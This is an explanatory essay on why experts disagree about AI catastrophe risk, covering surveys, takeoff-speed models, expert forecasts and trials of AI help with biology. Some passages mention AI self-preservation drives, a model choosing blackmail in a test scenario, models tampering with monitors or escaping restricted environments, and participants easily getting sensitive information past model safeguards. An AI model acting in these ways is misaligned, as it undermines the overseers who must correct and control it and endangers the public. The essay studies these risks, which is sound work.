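Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about 10% of those invited. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. The participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

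| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

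Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than other participants to expect AI to develop dangerous drives. The groups differed far more on whether people could turn such an AI off. This suggests that they disagree more about whether alignment failures can be repaired than about whether alignment will be imperfect. Even so, 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

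Apparently only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship program that funded the survey. The general contrast is probably real, but the exact size of the differences means little.

Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. When asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on, 63% of participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern about the risks could also lead to familiarity with the term, since people who are already worried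 have more reason to read about alignment.

The survey also gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the optimists in the 2023 study put in a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their views either. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts have never considered the pessimist argument, but others understand it and remain unconvinced.

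### What the cyber outcome would change

Very little of the evidence about training depends on whether cyber offense or defense has the advantage. A model that chooses blackmail in a fictional office scenario would do so whether or not the world's software were secure. Software security also wouldn't affect whether what a model learns from giving advice carries over to its actions, or whether it can recognize a test.

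Incidents with real systems depend more on the cyber offense-defense balance. If defenders were favored, a model that ignored its limits would break into fewer places and do less damage, but it would be just as willing to try. People might see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude that alignment had improved. If attackers were favored, the same willingness would produce more harm and more warnings.

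METR's verdict depends partly on the cyber outcome, since hacking is one of the abilities that could make a misaligned model dangerous. The optimists' safeguards outside the model also depend partly on it, because a model that can break out of a restricted environment or tamper with its monitor is harder to stop. For the invented pair, these effects change only the chance that nobody stops a dangerous AI. The two still disagree tenfold about how likely developers are to build one.

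## How fast AI would move past human ability

Optimists about alignment expect developers to find faults in weaker models and fix them before building stronger ones. Whether developers would have time for that depends on how quickly AI gets far beyond human ability. This takeoff speed is easy to confuse with the date at which AI reaches human ability, or with how fast the rest of the world adopts AI. Here is an invented pair who agree only about the date:

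| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches human experts | 2035 | 2035 |
| AI is far beyond human experts | 2036 | 2060 |
| Most companies have reorganized their work around AI | 2050 | 2045 |

The pessimist expects a faster takeoff than the optimist does, but slower adoption. In the pessimist's scenario, developers have one year to learn from mistakes at the human level, and then a few companies own vastly superhuman AI for fourteen years while most offices work much as before. Developers have 25 years in the optimist's scenario, and during the last fifteen most of the economy is using AI and running into its faults.

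Asking this pair when human-level AI will arrive would reveal no disagreement. A question about economic growth, like the one in the 2023 study, captures views on adoption as well as takeoff, because AI that stays in the laboratory adds little to world output.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make the case for taking a fast takeoff seriously. The group includes academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their scenario, AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while new chips and data centers take years.

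OpenAI alone could run an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands whom leading companies employ. It can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times either way, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

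More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The simplest model of this uses two quantities, the quality of AI software, *A*, and the amount of research effort, *E*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one. Now suppose AI does all the research, and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Then *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the growth rate of software quality is

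(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If λ is instead 0.75 and β is 1, growth fades, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Both cases start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

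| | Accelerating (r = 1.39) | Fading (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 18 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 89 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | 0.2 times |

The software ends up 512 times as good whether or not progress fades, but if progress fades, getting there takes more than seven years instead of a year and a half, and improvement keeps slowing.

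The accelerating figures are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, which favors acceleration, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, far enough to include the fading case's 0.75. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make r too low.

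Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind this model, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, a tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is a modest change, so the conclusion depends much more on r than on λ.

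Ord's more basic reservation is that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in its intelligence. An AI system that costs 512 times less to run isn't 512 times as clever, and a huge number of mediocre researchers might never do what one genius could. But developers could also use that labor to make AI more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound.

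### What could slow the loop down

AIs that do research, like human researchers, have to test their ideas, and experiments use computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of computing power and thinking, and ask how well one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two have equal weight and thinking increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no further increase in thinking would push it past double.

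Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. The required size of experiments may be the most important open question about takeoff, and AI companies hold most of the data that could answer it.

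Training time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more. In the accelerating case, the first three doublings in software quality take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so the third would take less time than training a new model. To keep up that pace, developers would have to make each new model several doublings better than the last, or keep improving a model without training a new one from scratch.

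Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. Even if it doesn't, growth can still be faster than exponential. This makes the most extreme curves in the literature, which few people took literally, somewhat less likely than they seemed, but a tenfold speedup doesn't require one of them.

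AI progress also depends on training data, and the supply of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Much of AI research allows similar checks, but biology allows fewer, so AI might advance quickly in AI research and still have to wait for slow experiments in other fields.

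### What companies have automated so far

Automation was moving quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

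The resulting speedup is much less certain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, collected several estimates in mid-2026. In an April survey, Anthropic staff estimated an average coding speedup of 4x, compared with 1.25x in a survey of heavy users seven months earlier. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, guesses the speedup is 2x.

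Even the highest figure is for coding, which is only part of the job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. If the same holds for AI research, doing that third four times as fast would make the whole job 1.33 times as fast, and doing it instantly would make the job 1.5 times as fast. A large speedup would require AI that can also decide what to try and judge the results.

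These measurements are therefore good evidence that companies are handing research over to AI, but they don't show what r will be after the handover. Chan and colleagues say the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### *AI 2027* against *AI as Normal Technology*

The best-known argument about takeoff is between two works published in April 2025. One, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two others, describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research inside a leading company and soon becomes superintelligent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, the dates were earlier than the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

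*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the reasoning. Someone invents a method, someone else builds a product with it, people start using the product, and organizations and laws slowly change to suit it. Each stage depends on lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken about two decades because they have to learn on real roads, where mistakes can hurt people.

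In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If AI needs far more practice, they argue, that is a weakness in how it learns from data, and research could fix it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such learning must take twenty years. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years moving around in the physical world. Learning efficiently also doesn't shorten every test. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however clever its designer is.

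Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about adoption. They cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users determine the pace, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. This is a strong reply when the forecast is about catastrophe, because a danger can begin inside one company even if hospitals and insurers are slow to adopt AI. The average user matters much more in forecasts of wages or growth.

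In November 2025, five of the authors published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. They agree on these points, among others:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. Automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically.
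- If someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The first two points make this disagreement a little like the one between Alice and Bob, who differed about how likely explosive growth was but agreed on what would follow from it. Both sides here accept that strong AGI would change everything, but they disagree about whether a company could build it in a laboratory.

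The disagreement about speed depends on where the main bottlenecks are. *AI 2027* argues that the main one is research ability, which is inside the company, so AI that automates research would remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main ones are outside the company, in the need to learn from real use and the time people and institutions take to change. Their 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, says AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They could accept *r* = 1.39 for AI software and still expect slow change in the world, because *A* in the model measures software and not what the software can get done.

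Neither side expects a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project says its predicted growth is perfectly continuous but steep, like the face of Mount Everest. An optimist who says only that progress will be "gradual" therefore hasn't contradicted that forecast.

### What 2026 did to their forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later pushed back their median dates for strong AGI. Between the scenario's publication and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. In 2026 the dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an earlier milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

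In its next update, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, for example. The group also changed its model to include the time it takes to train a new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. So the evidence of 2026 brought the expected date closer, while better modeling made the takeoff that followed somewhat slower. (Kokotajlo and Lifland both think takeoff will be faster than the model says, in Lifland's case mainly because it leaves out automated chip-making and wider automation of the economy.)

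Since mid-2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows, which its earlier forecasts left unclear. The new dates exclude any delay from regulation or voluntary pauses, so an optimist who trusts institutions could accept them and still expect later dates in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted, though less visibly. In their 2025 guide, they said the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan took the companies' plans for such AI seriously and asked the audience to suppose that one company succeeded within a year. His conclusion stayed the same, and he noted that even a self-improving AI couldn't cure a disease without clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also reported that AI agents had become much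 more accurate over about two years, but their reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute this view, which predicts slow effects even when abilities improve quickly. But Narayanan now says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, "such as through recursive self-improvement". Pessimists expect just such a discontinuity, so the framework gives little reassurance to someone who finds the accelerating case plausible.

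One of the joint essay's shared expectations already looks too cautious. The essay said AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues could cite AI systems that had, without help, found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. Another system had come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

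### Takeoff with the cyber balance settled

A company that automates its research uses its own models and chips, so the cyber outcome hardly affects how hard the next improvement is to find or how long a training run takes. It does affect who can automate research this way. Rivals can steal the leading model and use it to automate their own research if attackers are favored. If defenders are favored, a fast takeoff could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Chan and colleagues worry about such a lead because the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else.

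Pessimists think rapid AI progress does more harm where defense has to happen in the physical world. AI could speed up both attack and defense in cyberspace because both are largely digital. Protecting people from a new biological virus means making something for each of them and delivering it, which AI can speed up much less. A pessimist can therefore accept that defenders have won in cyberspace for good and still fear a fast takeoff.

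A takeoff might unsettle any cyber balance, because whoever had the best AI could soon overwhelm everyone else's defenses. But doubt about whether defenses would hold is part of the cyber disagreement, which we are supposing is settled. Someone with that doubt should first say how likely a catastrophe is if defenses *do* hold, and count the doubt separately.

### Slow and rapid progress in an expert panel

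The most recent forecasts about the speed of AI progress and the risk of catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. They are a broader group than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, so the two groups' forecasts are not directly comparable.

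*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the survey's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

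In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. They now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, so if they are still less worried about catastrophe, the reason can't be that they expect AGI later.

The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples of what rapid progress would mean, including AI that does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures on its own. These are the median expert's answers, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

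| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI causes global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI causes global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

As in the tournament, a global catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, die within five years. The headline figures for the two scenarios come only from the experts. The closest comparison with superforecasters is on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave that a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Their similar forecasts for the smaller disaster don't mean they agree about the chance of a global catastrophe.

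The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe is at least five times as high if AI progress is rapid, but the cybercrime losses they expect are only about 50% higher. That suggests they don't think of catastrophe as cybercrime on a larger scale. The comparison is weaker evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the FBI's figure for cybercrime losses counts money that victims report losing and might barely reflect a hostile state's attack on a power grid.

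The scenarios vary how far AI gets by 2030, which is closer to varying the date of human-level AI than the speed of takeoff, so the ratio of five doesn't measure the effect of takeoff speed. AI could reach human ability by 2030 and then improve slowly for decades. It could also progress slowly until 2030 and take off in 2045, and any catastrophe that followed would count toward the 2% in the slow scenario.

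Two hypothetical experts could give the same risk estimates while disagreeing about whether takeoff speed matters. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if takeoff is fast and 1% if it isn't, and the chance of a fast takeoff this century at 64% after rapid progress to 2030 and 7% after slow progress. The second thinks takeoff speed is irrelevant, but that governments won't be ready for human-level AI by 2030, so the risk is 10% if it arrives by then and 2% if it comes later. Both would therefore estimate a 10% risk in the rapid-progress scenario and 2% in the slow one. If they then learned that takeoff would be fast, the first would raise the estimate to 15% in either scenario, while the second wouldn't change either estimate.

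The panel's written reasons fit the second expert's view at least as well as the first's. Optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but an early arrival does that just as a fast takeoff does. To separate the two effects, the panel would have to fix the year AI matches human experts and vary only how long it then takes to far surpass them.

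## How much AI adds to biological danger

Two people can agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether it will help someone start a deadly epidemic. Much of the public argument is about biological uplift, which researchers can measure in trials. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on several other numbers, and the two sides may disagree more about those.

### Four factors

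The simplest estimate multiplies four things: how many people seriously try to cause an epidemic, how likely each attempt is to release a working pathogen, how likely that pathogen is to be capable of enormous harm, and how likely defenses are to fail. Here is an invented pair who agree completely on the first two, and so on how much uplift AI provides:

| | Optimist, no AI | Optimist, with AI | Pessimist, no AI | Pessimist, with AI |
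|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts by 2100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An attempt releases a working pathogen | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| It could kill a tenth of humanity if nobody responded | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Defenses fail to prevent that | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Global catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

(Strictly, the last row gives the expected number of catastrophes, which is almost the same as the chance of one when the number is small.)

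Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. This uplift adds only 0.09 percentage points to the optimist's risk estimate, because the optimist thinks few pathogens could kill so many people and defenses would usually hold. It adds 4.5 points to the pessimist's. A trial that measured the uplift perfectly would confirm what both already believe, and the pessimist's estimate would still be 50 times the optimist's.

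In this exercise, changing only the second row can mislead if AI also affects other factors. People who hear that AI makes success more likely may be more willing to try, and AI could also help defenders develop a vaccine.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates factors like these for attacks by individuals and very small groups. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%, and the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could do so from 20% to 40%. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

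The risk rises less than the number of capable people because the biologists, whom AI helps least, account for most of the risk without AI. Though few, they are by Righetti's estimate ten times as likely as other science graduates to try. The sevenfold rise depends partly on a guess that people outside this group would be twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help. Without that guess, Righetti's figures give a four- or fivefold rise.

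Biological attacks have been very rare, so nobody has good data on motive. Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so they overlap. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. These cases fit the idea that trained people matter most, but the fact that the research could have supported a weapon is not evidence that anyone wanted one.

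### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of uplift, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

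AI may still have helped. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one core task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that chance could just about explain. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

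The effect was much larger on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer-based problems from eight sets.

| | Laboratory trial | Written trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| AI models | Mainly mid-2025 | Mainly mid-2025 |
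| Measure | Success at a typical task (pooled estimate) | Accuracy |
| With AI, compared with internet only | 1.4 times | 4.16 times |
| 95% range | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI alone can do even better. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 test on practical laboratory problems in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in each expert's own specialty.

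AI developers also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon and found that AI gave them notable help. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier studies of how much AI helps novices had often involved only eight to ten people.

The baseline matters when comparing these studies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the developer Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether releasing Beam would make matters worse, but it doesn't measure uplift compared with having no AI. If every developer compares its model with the last one, a series of small increases could add up to a large one.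 The trial also left out laboratory skill and access to materials.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

The two large trials got different results partly because in a written test the AI can supply the answer itself. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the written trial partly tested the models, and the novices sometimes lowered the score. Newer AI doesn't explain the difference, because both trials used mainly models from mid-2025.

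Someone using AI in a laboratory still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues found that both groups in their study, with and without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show things that written instructions can't. Over the study's eight weeks, AI users also became less convinced that AI was helping them. The people without AI had up to 156 hours to find things out for themselves, which may have reduced AI's advantage.

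Participants were held back by wrong advice from the AI as well as by poor laboratory skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one core task. The original analysis suggested that 56 AI users had chosen suitable materials and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. The AI had often given the others wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

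Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore decent evidence about the AI of that summer, but weak evidence about today's AI and weaker still about the rest of the century. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and warn against relying on inexperience for security at all. (They work at SecureBio, the biosecurity group that carried out the reanalysis with RAND.)

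Optimists can point to recent evidence that AI still struggles with laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked them what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, though one-sentence hints showed they often had the knowledge they needed. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Tests may also overstate AI's abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built from published figures can miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work.

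Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers AI agents that work with specialized biological software and automated equipment. These agents could replace some of the skill the novices lacked, but neither large trial tested them.

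### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

To turn test results into estimates of danger, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

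| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI passed a written test than if half of non-experts could make a virus, though making a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would have other dangerous abilities too.

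OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, while the median respondent had not expected AI to do so until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the experts should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial, their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups and definitions differ somewhat, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that passing the written test mattered less than the experts had predicted.

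*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes that later survey. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists had expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

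The survey also shows that forecasters expect danger to grow much less than uplift. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would slightly more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Like the optimist in the invented pair, these forecasters seem to think that other things limit the danger.

The institute says that the superforecasters' results in the first study were similar to the experts'. A review of Righetti's model by six specialists and five superforecasters supports this. The group's medians were close to the original's, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. If optimists and pessimists about AI agree as closely as these two groups did, biology accounts for less of their disagreement than its prominence suggests.

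But similar medians can hide large differences between individuals. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although Parry and colleagues found that it narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Biology specialists also aren't the pessimists in the AI debate, so their agreement with superforecasters doesn't show that AI safety researchers would agree with either group.

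### Why biological defense is different

A defensive advantage in cyberspace doesn't imply one in biology, where defenses are harder to produce and distribute. Once a software patch is written, copying it a billion times costs almost nothing, though installing it can still be slow, as the PHP episode showed. Giving everyone alive two doses of a vaccine would mean making, transporting and injecting 16 billion doses. Even if AI designed the vaccine in a day, an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow 64-fold in the first month of production.

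AI might rewrite old software to remove its weaknesses, but nobody can rewrite the human body that way. Deaths also can't be reversed, whereas a company that loses its data can restore a copy. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that several forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them.

Some differences between biological and cyber attacks favor the defender in biology. Malicious software can cross the world in minutes, but a disease travels only as fast as the people who carry it, and they can slow it by staying home. A good mask or air filter can also work against a germ that nobody has studied, whereas a software patch repairs only a flaw that someone has found. Biological weapons are hard to aim, and many of the forecasters doubted that a government or terrorist group would choose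 one over a bomb. Most of these protections would still work if attackers won in cyberspace, so the cyber outcome is a poor guide to biology whichever side wins.

### Screening, detection and protective equipment

Optimists argue that society has several chances to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and which sequences they order. Health agencies can detect an unusual outbreak early, and protective equipment can keep essential workers safe until a vaccine arrives.

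The experts' forecasts support the first part of this. Safeguards on AI and compulsory screening lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing almost nine tenths of the increase they attributed to AI. But the lower estimate assumes that AI companies can stop people from getting around the safeguards and that the law requires every DNA supplier to screen. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. Gounder also finds gaps in DNA order screening and in US rules on risky research. Downloadable models further weaken the case for expecting such a large reduction.

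Screening also works better against individuals than against states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state program, which other countries have to deter instead. Suppose screening blocks nine tenths of the danger from individuals. The invented pessimist's 5% estimate then falls to 0.5% if individuals account for all of it, but only to 2.75% if half comes from states that screening can't stop.

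Detection and protective equipment work after the release, so they don't depend on who the attacker is. If they reduced the pessimist's chance that defenses fail from 50% to the optimist's 10%, the pessimist's overall estimate would fall from 5% to 1%. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of ten, because the pessimist and the optimist would still disagree about how many pathogens could kill a tenth of humanity. These defenses also require equipment that exists before the outbreak and somebody to act on an early warning, so an optimist who relies on them is also predicting that institutions will provide both.

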